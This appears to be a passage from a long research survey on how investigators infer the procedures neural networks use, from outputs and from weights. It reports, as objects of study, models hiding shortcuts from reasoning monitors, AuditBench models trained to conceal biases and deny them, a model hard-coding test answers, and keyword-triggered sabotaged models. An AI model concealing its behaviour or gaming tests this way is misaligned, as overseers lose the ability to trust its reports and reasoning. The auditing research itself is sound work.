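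There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so a complete corpus would fit in a small file. If two networks get everything right, one using the Clock and the other the Pizza, their files are identical. But a network also gives each possible answer c a score before it picks the highest. With w for the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores from one circle are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

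For the correct answer, c = a + b and the last cosine is 1, so the Clock gives every correct answer the same score. The Pizza's score for a correct answer is the distance from the midpoint to the center, which depends on how far apart a and b are. In one of the two networks, the scores depended strongly on that gap. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

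Both networks had the same task but differed in *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how information from different inputs combines. The Clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply inputs. The researchers held the Pizza network's attention fixed, so it couldn't. The training data alone would have given no reason to expect one procedure over the other.

### Were there really two procedures?

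In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues replied in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the Clock and the Pizza are not different. They examined the same two designs and reported that both carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The original theorem lets us recover a number from several remainders. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5, it must be 11. Because 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way, so the networks use a looser method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tested one of Zhong and colleagues' own Pizza networks and found units that respond to numbers roughly 4 apart, because their signal repeats 15 times around the circle and 59/15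 is about 3.93. Units whose signals repeat at other rates respond to other groups of numbers, and a few such groups together leave only one candidate.

Under that analysis, the two networks still differ at a low level, so the disagreement is mostly about how much detail a "procedure" should include. That depends on what we want to know. The distinction between Clock and Pizza is useful for predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong, but the common description may be better for understanding what kind of solution training tends to find.

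If the reply is right, it somewhat weakens the second premise, because training may reliably arrive at only one broad kind of procedure even though many could produce the same sums. The premise still holds, since a table of all 3,481 sums would give the same answers and isn't an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem under any interpretation.

An account of a procedure can also leave out how one of its steps works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked a key step of the Pizza algorithm, doubling the midpoint's angle, by running one layer of the network on every input. They confirmed what the layer does without explaining how, so their account of that layer is only weakly equivalent to it.

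### What a network's wrong answers revealed

The best evidence that outputs can reveal a method comes from *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023). The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton trained small transformers to compute it for pairs of numbers up to a million, written as strings of digits, and studied only the models' inputs and outputs.

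In base 10, a network got 84.7% of random pairs right. That sounds respectable, but it was correct for only 13 of the first 100 possible GCDs. It did well because small GCDs are common (about 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1). Its answers followed three rules:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The correct answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the products of these with 5 and 25.
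3. When the network is wrong, it gives the largest number on that list that divides the true GCD.

For example, the GCD of 12 and 18 is 6, but the network cannot account for the factor 3. The only numbers on the list that divide both are 1 and 2, so the rule gives 2.

The rules also account for the network's overall accuracy. The chance that two random numbers have GCD k is 6/(π²k²). Adding this up over the 13 values gives about 84.3%, close to the 84.7% that Charton measured.

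If the network had always found the correct greatest common divisor, its answers would have fitted any correct method, including Euclid's, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Its errors ruled out Euclid's method, which works equally well whether a common factor is 2 or 3. Networks trained in two different bases made different errors, so the errors also depended on how the numbers were written.

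| True GCD | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 |

Although the GCD of two numbers is the same in every base, the easy tests for divisibility depend on the base. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. In base 2, the number of zeros at the end shows which powers of 2 divide it, and there is no comparable test for 5. The network was evidently using the final digits of its inputs.

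Psychologists have used errors in the same way. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes a study in which people who saw letters briefly mistook E for F or L more often than the reverse. We would expect this if people build up a letter from separate strokes and sometimes miss one, since an E without its bottom stroke is an F.

With more training or better-chosen examples, Charton's networks learned further primes, usually in order of size. One network in base 1000 seemed to stop improving for 100 rounds of training, but then its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. It then learned GCDs that are multiples of 3. Once a network has learned 3, the rule correctly gives 6 as the GCD of 12 and 18. Charton describes the procedure as a sieve in which each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into those divisible by it and those that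 aren't.

### Where that explanation stopped

Charton's rules no longer held when he made every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in the training data. In base 10, the network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group changed from one round of training to the next. For pairs with a GCD of 1, it answered 1 in one round, 73 two rounds later and then 7. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%.

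A base 1000 network was harder to explain. After 400 rounds, it gave 18 different answers within a single group, none of them more than 13% of the time, and Charton writes that its predictions were no longer explainable. Yet it later got 95 of the first 100 GCDs right, more than any of the networks that did follow the rules. This suggests that the method may not work on the strongest systems.

Even where the rules work perfectly, they describe which answer comes out and not how the network computes it. Here are two programs that follow them:

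- Look at the last digits of both numbers, list the divisors they reveal, and return the largest one in common.
- Compute the true GCD by Euclid's method, then remove every factor that isn't on the list.

The second program is absurd, and the order in which the networks learned primes makes it very unlikely. But the two programs would give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Charton got similar results from two older types of network, so the behavior doesn't identify the type of network either.

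Knowing a limit on a system's size can rule out some possible methods without inspecting its weights. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters got 93.3% of random pairs right. There are a trillion possible pairs, so the network can't have stored the answers in a table. As with Moore's box, knowing the system's size narrows the possibilities more than a longer record of its behavior would.

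### Do traces close the gap?

The obvious remedy is to ask solvers to show their working. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving problems in logic and chess, then compared the transcripts with the intermediate steps of a computer program. Intermediate steps are better evidence of the method than the answer alone, because two procedures that give the same answer often pass through different stages. But Pylyshyn warns that people sometimes report what they think they were doing instead of what they did.

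Language models have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the network hadn't used it. A model can learn to explain addition from textbooks and learn to do it in some other way.

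An explanation given afterward is the weakest kind of trace. The reasoning that a model writes before answering should be better, because the model reads it back as it goes and can depend on it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how faithful this reasoning is and found that it can still leave things out.

Training can make the omissions worse. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

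Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. In this case, the solutions were more reliable evidence of what it was doing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports this reading. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

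A trace is most trustworthy when the system couldn't have done the work without it. For example, an idea that one Navier–Stokes agent got from another presumably had to pass through the messages between them. A researcher can test whether a model depends on an ordinary reasoning trace by changing a number halfway through and letting the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change accordingly, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

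### Unfamiliar inputs and the cost of each answer

Charton's study relied mostly on errors to infer the system's method, but a very good system makes few of them. Unfamiliar inputs can produce more errors, and these inputs are most useful when two candidate procedures predict different results, as completing the square and the equation solver's search do for x² + 10x = 1200. Another approach is to change how a problem is written without changing the problem. If a system proves a theorem in its usual notation but fails when somebody renames everything, it may have been recalling a proof it had seen.

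The cost of each answer can separate procedures that never disagree. Two correct ways to find a GCD are Euclid's method and counting down from the smaller number until something divides both. They find different problems hard:

| Numbers | GCD | Divisions in Euclid's method | Numbers tried when counting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 13 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 1,000 and 999 | 1 | 2 | 999 |

The answers are the same in both rows, but counting down is much faster on the first pair and Euclid's method is faster on the second. We can therefore tell the two methods apart without knowing how long a single step takes.

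Pylyshyn calls this *relative complexity evidence*, and his main example is an experiment by Saul Sternberg in the 1960s. People memorized a few letters and then had to decide whether a new letter was among them. If they checked the list one letter at a time and stopped at a match, a list of n letters would take n checks when the new letter was absent but only (n + 1)/2 on average when it was present. Each extra letter should therefore add half as much time when the new letter is present as when it is absent. Sternberg found that it added the same amount in both cases. This suggests that people check the whole list even after finding the letter, though most of us would not have said we were doing that. Pylyshyn notes that the facts are somewhat more complicated and that researchers still disagree about them.

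Timing is evidence about a procedure only if time reflects the number of steps, which is an assumption about the machinery. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects to the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that neither processing times nor verbal reports can decide between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, so psychologists have to study the brain at the same time. Pylyshyn holds that every science relies on such assumptions and has to justify them independently.

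A standard transformer runs through the same layers for every word fragment it produces, so the time it takes to give a one-word answer doesn't show whether the problem was hard. The length of its written reasoning and the number of attempts it needs can vary with difficulty, so an investigator can use those instead of time, or use scores like those of the Pizza network if they are available.

A corpus of checked proofs contains little of this evidence. The proof assistant has removed the errors, somebody else has chosen the problems, and a finished proof doesn't show how much effort it took to find. A list of the problems the system failed on, with the number of tokens it used on each, would probably be more useful for working out how it proves theorems than another hundred correct proofs.

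## How is a method recovered from a network's weights?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Its researchers examine a network's weights and activations, propose an explanation, and test it by changing part of the computation and checking how the output changes. The Clock and the Pizza are explanations of this kind. Most of this work produces a *circuit*, a diagram of which parts of the network pass information to which others. A few methods produce something that other people can use directly, such as a short program or a set of chess lessons.

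### An early success with small networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a system that automatically turns trained networks into Python code. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory, called the hidden state, from each item to the next.

One of these networks learned to add two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at every step. When the researchers recorded about 10,000 of its hidden states, the states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits. MIPS worked out which cluster follows which, tried every way of labeling the clusters with two bits, and kept the labeling that gave the shortest program. These two lines do the work:

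```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here c and d are the bits to add, b is the carry, and `next_a` is the next digit of the answer. The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the carrying method taught in school, but in base 2, and MIPS found it without any examples of code.

The program is good evidence about the network's procedure because the program's states correspond to clusters inside the network. MIPS examines the states directly, whereas Moore's experimenter, working from outside the box, could only establish a minimum number of them.

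MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when noise blurred the clusters or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of a few separate states. The networks were unusually easy to read because MIPS had searched for the smallest one that could do each task.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Language models are transformers, which are harder to translate. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for small ones. To *decompile* software is to turn machine code back into readable source code. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and Huang and colleagues use a version with four main operations:

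- `select` scores how relevant each earlier position in the input is to the current one.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions so far, using those scores as weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

At every position, a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, and each part of the network adds its result to that list. After a few layers, the contributions are thoroughly mixed. The translation keeps them in separate variables, starting with one for the symbol at each position and another for the position itself. Whenever an attention head averages over earlier positions, the program creates one new variable for the averaged symbols and another for the averaged positions. Every number in these variables has a plain meaning, such as the share of earlier symbols that are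 "a".

Keeping contributions separate works only if processing their sum gives the same result as processing each one and adding the results. Multiplying by a fixed number meets this condition, since 3(x + y) = 3x + 3y. But transformers also use *layer normalization*, which divides the list by a measure of how spread out its numbers are, so changing one contribution changes the divisor for all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed scaling can replace each layer normalization with almost no effect on the output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the program computes exactly what the transformer does.

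The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a network with four attention heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every variable, so the four heads together multiply the number of variables by five. The part of the layer that works on each position separately then doubles that number. Over four layers, the count rises from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. Each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it can use, or four million lines in the last layer. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a network with one layer.

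### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by *causal intervention*. They remove an input to one of its lines, or replace it with a constant, and check whether the predictions change. Testing the pieces one at a time would take too long, so they attach an adjustable gate to each piece and train the gates to shut off as many pieces as possible while keeping the predictions close to the originals. They begin with large groups of lines, so the computer never has to write out all 16 million lines. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple named operations, such as "select the previous position".

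Decompilation counts as a success if the short program matches the network's response on at least 90% of test inputs. When the network makes several predictions for one input, the program has to match all of them. Decompilation produced the same three-line program for two networks trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string, one with the 56-line translation and one with the 16-million-line translation. The program counts how often each symbol appears and picks the one with the highest count.

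Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It means the final program can disagree with the network on up to one input in ten, since the program is guaranteed to be exact only before pruning. Each remaining line comes from identifiable parts of the network, and removing the other parts makes little difference, which is better evidence about the procedure than agreement on outputs.

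### A recovered program for matching brackets

One network learned to read strings of nested brackets, up to four deep, and predict which symbols could come next. In slightly simplified notation, its decompiled program has four lines:

```
shares = aggregate(token)
checks = element_wise_op(shares)
scores = project(checks)
answer = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 has no selector, so it gives all the symbols so far equal weight and outputs the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and a marker that begins every string. Because the marker appears only once, its share gives the length of the string. For example, after the marker and `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. Subtracting the closing share from the opening share and dividing by the marker's share gives 1, the number of brackets still open.

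Line 2 applies three rules to these shares. An opening bracket may come next if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. The last two lines turn the results into a yes or no for each symbol.

Someone who saw only the predictions could work out the three rules, but not that the network gets the depth from averages. Knowing about the averages helps predict the network's mistakes. One more open bracket changes the shares by a quarter when there are four symbols, but by less than a hundredth when there are 150, so we would expect errors on very long strings. The network was perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols and got 98.3% of the longer ones right. This fits the expectation, though the small drop could have another cause.

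Line 2 is still a learned function, and the researchers infer its rules from how it responds to sample inputs. The account of the Pizza algorithm left a similar gap.

### Which networks can be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept at least the network that did best on long inputs. The figures in the table are numbers of tasks.

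| Kind of task | Coped with longer inputs | Decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This pattern makes sense because a short RASP program usually works the same way at any length. A network that relies on quirks of short inputs may have no short program to find. Partway through training, one network learning to copy strings got 99.9% of short inputs right but only 81% of the longest ones, and the method failed on it. By the end of training, it got 99.1% of the longest inputs right, and the method worked.

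Good results on short inputs don't guarantee a short program even for those inputs. Six networks were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on short inputs, three of the six became much easier to simplify, but the other three did not.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Five of the formal-language networks were perfect on the longest inputs but couldn't be decompiled, because replacing their layer normalization changed their behavior too much. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a tidy method. In another experiment, with ten networks per task, the technique decompiled a few networks that did poorly on long inputs.

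That experiment also suggests that a network's answers don't always determine its procedure. Ten networks of the same design learned one copying task and coped with longer inputs. The method decompiled seven of them and found four different programs. But all ten networks that learned to find the most frequent symbol yielded the same program, so training does sometimes lead to a single procedure.

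### Building the network to be readable

Another approach is to design the network so that it is easy to translate. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weights to Code* with the Discrete Transformer, which stores each result as a separate number instead of adding everything into one list. An attention head may only copy a number from one position to another, and each calculating unit may use only two numbers. Early in training, the network can blend several possible inputs, but it gradually settles on definite inputs for each unit.

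To extract the program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head looks back a fixed number of positions or finds the largest or smallest recent value. For each calculating unit, they search for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1. Its extracted code contained odd constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but simplified to

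x + y − 2xy

which gives 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The extracted programs were essentially perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Unlike MIPS, the new method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average. Its worst result was 2% accuracy on a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. The set of tasks was favorable because Zhang and colleagues had left out those whose rules their formula search couldn't express.

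They could also steer the network toward a different method. On a task about a spring, it normally learned to compute each output from the two before it:

y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

When they hid those two outputs, it learned another rule:

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

The rules are equivalent, because applying the first to y(t−1) gives y(t−2) − y(t−3) + x(t−1), and substituting this back gives the second. This is useful for someone who wants several methods for one problem. It also means the extracted method depends partly on the design, so it may not be the one an ordinary transformer would learn.

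### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without running code. It could also often identify what a small network did by reading its weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

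Astra wrote a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network into Python. Both models received the weights and the game's rules and source code, and were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Within about six minutes, each had written a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

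The two models agreed on how the network plays. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The next layer moves the paddle to that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

This was an easy case because Astra had, in effect, written a program and stored it as weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the first layer uses only 6 of its 32 units. Many of the nonzero weights are in the hundreds, so the units they feed are either fully off or fully on, like `if` statements. A network trained in the usual way has almost no zero weights, their typical size is 0.08, and each behavior may depend on many of them at once. Astra and Opus 5.5 also reproduced the behavior of three weaker written networks in every state tested, including their mistakes, so the networks were evidently easy to decompile because of how they were written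 rather than how well they played.

Many tasks have no short program to write down this way. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Training a network of the same size gave 97%, and simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%.

A harder test used networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained on three new games. Astra saw the weights three times for each game and had to describe how the game worked.

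| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous | The player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing, not by stepping on it |
| An asteroid tries to hit a ship | A moving target on the bottom row, with hazards on the way | The ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter stays on the middle row | The player never leaves that row | "Up" and "down" fire shots (one attempt in three got this right), and missed shots wrap around the screen |

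The layout is easy to recover because each weight in the first layer belongs to one square of the board and one kind of object. If that kind of object never appears on a square, training leaves the corresponding weights near their small starting values. The sizes of the weights therefore form a map of where things appeared, which a person can see in a simple plot. One early Whac-A-Mole network had used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. Recovering how the game works is much harder because it requires understanding how the layers combine.

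*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar limit when Opus 5.5 read image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, because certain running averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, and the stored values were close to 0.9³ = 0.729. But it also mistook a satellite photo classifier for an animal classifier, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog".

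To find out where such labels came from, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of vehicle and animal pictures. Opus 5.5 still found the four vehicle outputs in their new places, so the grouping came from the weights. But it named the outputs from memory, using CIFAR-10's usual order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. Opus 5.5 also had no calculation tools, so a version that could run code might do better.

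Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra pairs of small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. When the sabotage was part of the model's training from the start, Astra identified the sabotaged model in all 10 attempts. It detected changes to some rarely used symbols in that model, but mistook those symbols for the trigger and never found the real keyword. Reading weights could therefore help decide which model to investigate, even when it doesn't reveal what the model will do.

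### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A recovered method can be a set of concepts rather than a program. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, even though it never saw a human game during training. This approach can find only concepts that people already have, and it may miss much of what makes a system strong. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network and detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

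Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented each concept as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer of AlphaZero's network. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

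To find these weights, they used AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations from a position, and compared the line of play it preferred with worse ones. Suppose three units have activations of 2, 1 and 5 in the preferred line and 2, 4 and 1 in a worse one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give the lines scores of 5 and 1, so one unit is enough to separate them. The real method requires the preferred line to score higher at every step, compares it with several worse lines, and uses as few units as it can. It can also find weights for something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

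Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that passed two tests:

- *The concept had to be teachable.* They trained another AI system on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked that this helped it to play similar positions.
- *The concept had to be new.* They compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by grandmasters' games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's.

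In one example, White has a strong attack against Black's king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

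They therefore taught the concepts through examples instead of words. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved. The study was very small and compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice with such unusual positions could explain part of the gain. Still, it is striking that some of the world's best players could learn something from the network's activations.

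The lessons were positions with their solutions, which anyone could have taken from AlphaZero's play. The activations showed which solutions belonged together, and anti-unification needs this kind of grouping. Sorting a large collection of AI-written proofs by the activations that produced them might be more practical than translating the network into a program. But the grandmasters still had to work out the shared idea themselves, and nobody has written it down as a rule.

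### How far is this from a proof strategy?

No method described here comes close to recovering how a frontier model proves theorems. Huang and colleagues' networks had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. If the number of variables kept growing tenfold with every layer, a 40-layer network would have about 10⁴⁰ variables. Pruning avoids writing them all out, but it helps only if a short program exists. Huang and colleagues doubt that one exists for a whole language model, because its training data are so varied.

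A network may instead contain small programs for particular jobs. For example, the program recovered from one of the copying networks looks for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism, called an *induction head*, in real language models. A model proving a theorem may well use it to repeat an expression from an earlier line, but finding this mechanism would explain very little about why the proof works.

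It would also be hard to tell whether someone had recovered the right strategy. A sorting program decompiled from a network passes if it gives the same output as the network on most inputs. But a model asked twice for a proof may write two different ones, so a correct explanation of its strategy might not reproduce either one. A better test would be to disable the supposed strategy inside the network and check whether the model stops finding proofs that need it but still finds others.

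Schut and colleagues' approach may be easier to transfer because it doesn't need a complete account of the network. A prover that searches through possible tactics also produces better and worse lines of proof from the same starting point, and the proof assistant shows which ones succeed. So far, they have tried their method only on AlphaZero. Applying it to a model such as the one behind OpenAI's October manuscripts would also require access to that model's activations.

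Even with that access, researchers would have a great deal to read. Goworek and colleagues point out that J-Lens, an Anthropic tool for describing a model's internal activity, produces more text than the model itself. They suggest having AI agents do some of the repetitive inspection.

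## How do output-based and weight-based methods compare?

Output-based methods take less work and apply to more systems, but only weight-based methods can test a claim about a network's procedure by changing its computation. Researchers have compared the two at finding hidden tendencies in language models, such as flattery, and the best output-based tools did better. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for problem-solving strategies.

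| | Output-based methods | Weight-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Finished solutions, or permission to query the system | The network's weights or activations |
| What they recover | Reusable lemmas, tactics and functions, or rules that predict answers | Part of the procedure, such as a circuit, a short program or a concept |
| How to check a claim | Try it on held-out problems or new queries | Alter the computation and see whether the output changes as predicted |
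| Cost | Usually low | Usually high, especially in specialists' time |
| Scale | Thousands of solutions, from any system | Whole programs from small networks, fragments from large ones |
| Characteristic error | Crediting the system with a pattern that came from the problems or the editing | Mistaking something that accompanies a procedure for the procedure |

The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes behavioral tests as fast, inexpensive and easy to scale. Looking inside a network takes more computing, more researcher time and more complicated experiments. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only how a network chose a single word fragment, and a written proof can contain thousands.

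The survey gives a good reason to use weight-based methods even though they take more resources. Tests of outputs can confirm that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If none of a prover's 500 published proofs uses a certain lemma, the prover may be unable to use the lemma, or the lemma may not have been useful for those problems.

### A perfect score that meant little

A researcher with access to activations can still misread a pattern. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model has separate internal modes for three kinds of reasoning (applying rules, generalizing from observations, and choosing the best explanation). They took 250 questions of each kind from three standard test sets and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's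 activations, to identify the kind of reasoning. At one layer, the probe identified it correctly every time.

But each kind of question came from its own test set, so the probe could have been recognizing the test set. Questions in two of the sets had four possible answers and those in the third had two, and the sets also differed in vocabulary and subject. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that a simple formula could predict from the test set, number of answer options and response length, the probe's accuracy fell to chance level, about 33.5%.

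That drop was bound to happen because the kind of reasoning and the source were the same label in this experiment, so removing one also removed the other. The result shows that the perfect score wasn't evidence of separate modes, but it can't rule them out.

The better evidence came from the model's written reasoning and from interventions. The reasoning resembled the expected kind only 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Pushing the activations from one supposed mode toward another did not have a clearly greater effect than pushing them in random directions. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in largely the same way throughout. However, a nine-point gap over hundreds of questions is unlikely to be luck, so the model's reasoning may still differ somewhat between modes.

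### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

The largest comparison of the two kinds of tool uses *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit to the behavior when asked.

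Each behavior appears in four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it and two from example conversations. Within each pair, one model received a stronger form of concealment training than the other.

An AI agent investigates one model at a time and makes ten final guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any of them is right. The agent can always converse with the model, and in most runs it has one other tool. Some of these tools use only the model's outputs, while others read or alter its activations. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

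With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the three best output-based tools, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. (These are revised figures. In March, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for conversation alone and over 50% for the best tools.)

The results for weight-based tools depended on how the model had learned its behavior:

| How the model learned to behave and to hide it | Effect of weight-based tools, on average |
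|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, weaker concealment | Almost none (about 34% with or without them) |
| Documents, stronger concealment | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool can make results worse by wasting the agent's effort. One weight-based tool, meant to make the models more honest, often made them report faults they didn't have. The agent investigated these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

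Weight-based tools sometimes made a large difference. One document-trained model was biased against regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model. It succeeded in 8 runs with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features that people can label, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two output-based tools, so it didn't need access to the network's internals.

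Another model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the weight-based tools helped find this, while one output-based tool revealed it in 15 of 16 runs. Reading activations still requires choosing the right inputs, which probably explains the difference. Most of the weight-based tools examined the model's activations on 50 general prompts, which were unlikely to activate concepts related to Anthropic's researchers.

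### Why the output-based tools won

The three best tools all use a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Without the second model, the same techniques succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than conversation. The tools' advantage therefore came largely from those prompts, not because outputs are generally better to study than activations. Weight-based tools might also improve with better support, though the researchers had already filtered those tools' results in several stages to make them readable.

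Useful evidence doesn't always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

An earlier experiment seemed to favor weight-based methods. In 2025 Anthropic built an agent to find the hidden goal of a specially trained model, a task it had first given to four teams of researchers. The agent could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the model's training data. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic reported that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to success.

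The two results are compatible. The 2025 experiment had a single target, and the study that created that target also inspired AuditBench's method of training on documents. Document-trained models are the ones on which weight-based tools helped in AuditBench. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same challenge, so the success rates may be unrepresentative. Searching the training data is a separate kind of method, neither output-based nor weight-based, and it requires access that outsiders almost never have.

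*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two methods for finding differences between a retrained model and a reference model. The weight-based method isolates the main change that training made to the weights, while the output-based method uses only the probabilities that the models assign to possible next words. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the weight-based method did much better than earlier methods, and the output-based method matched it. So access to the weights gave no clear advantage, even on the models where it should have helped most.

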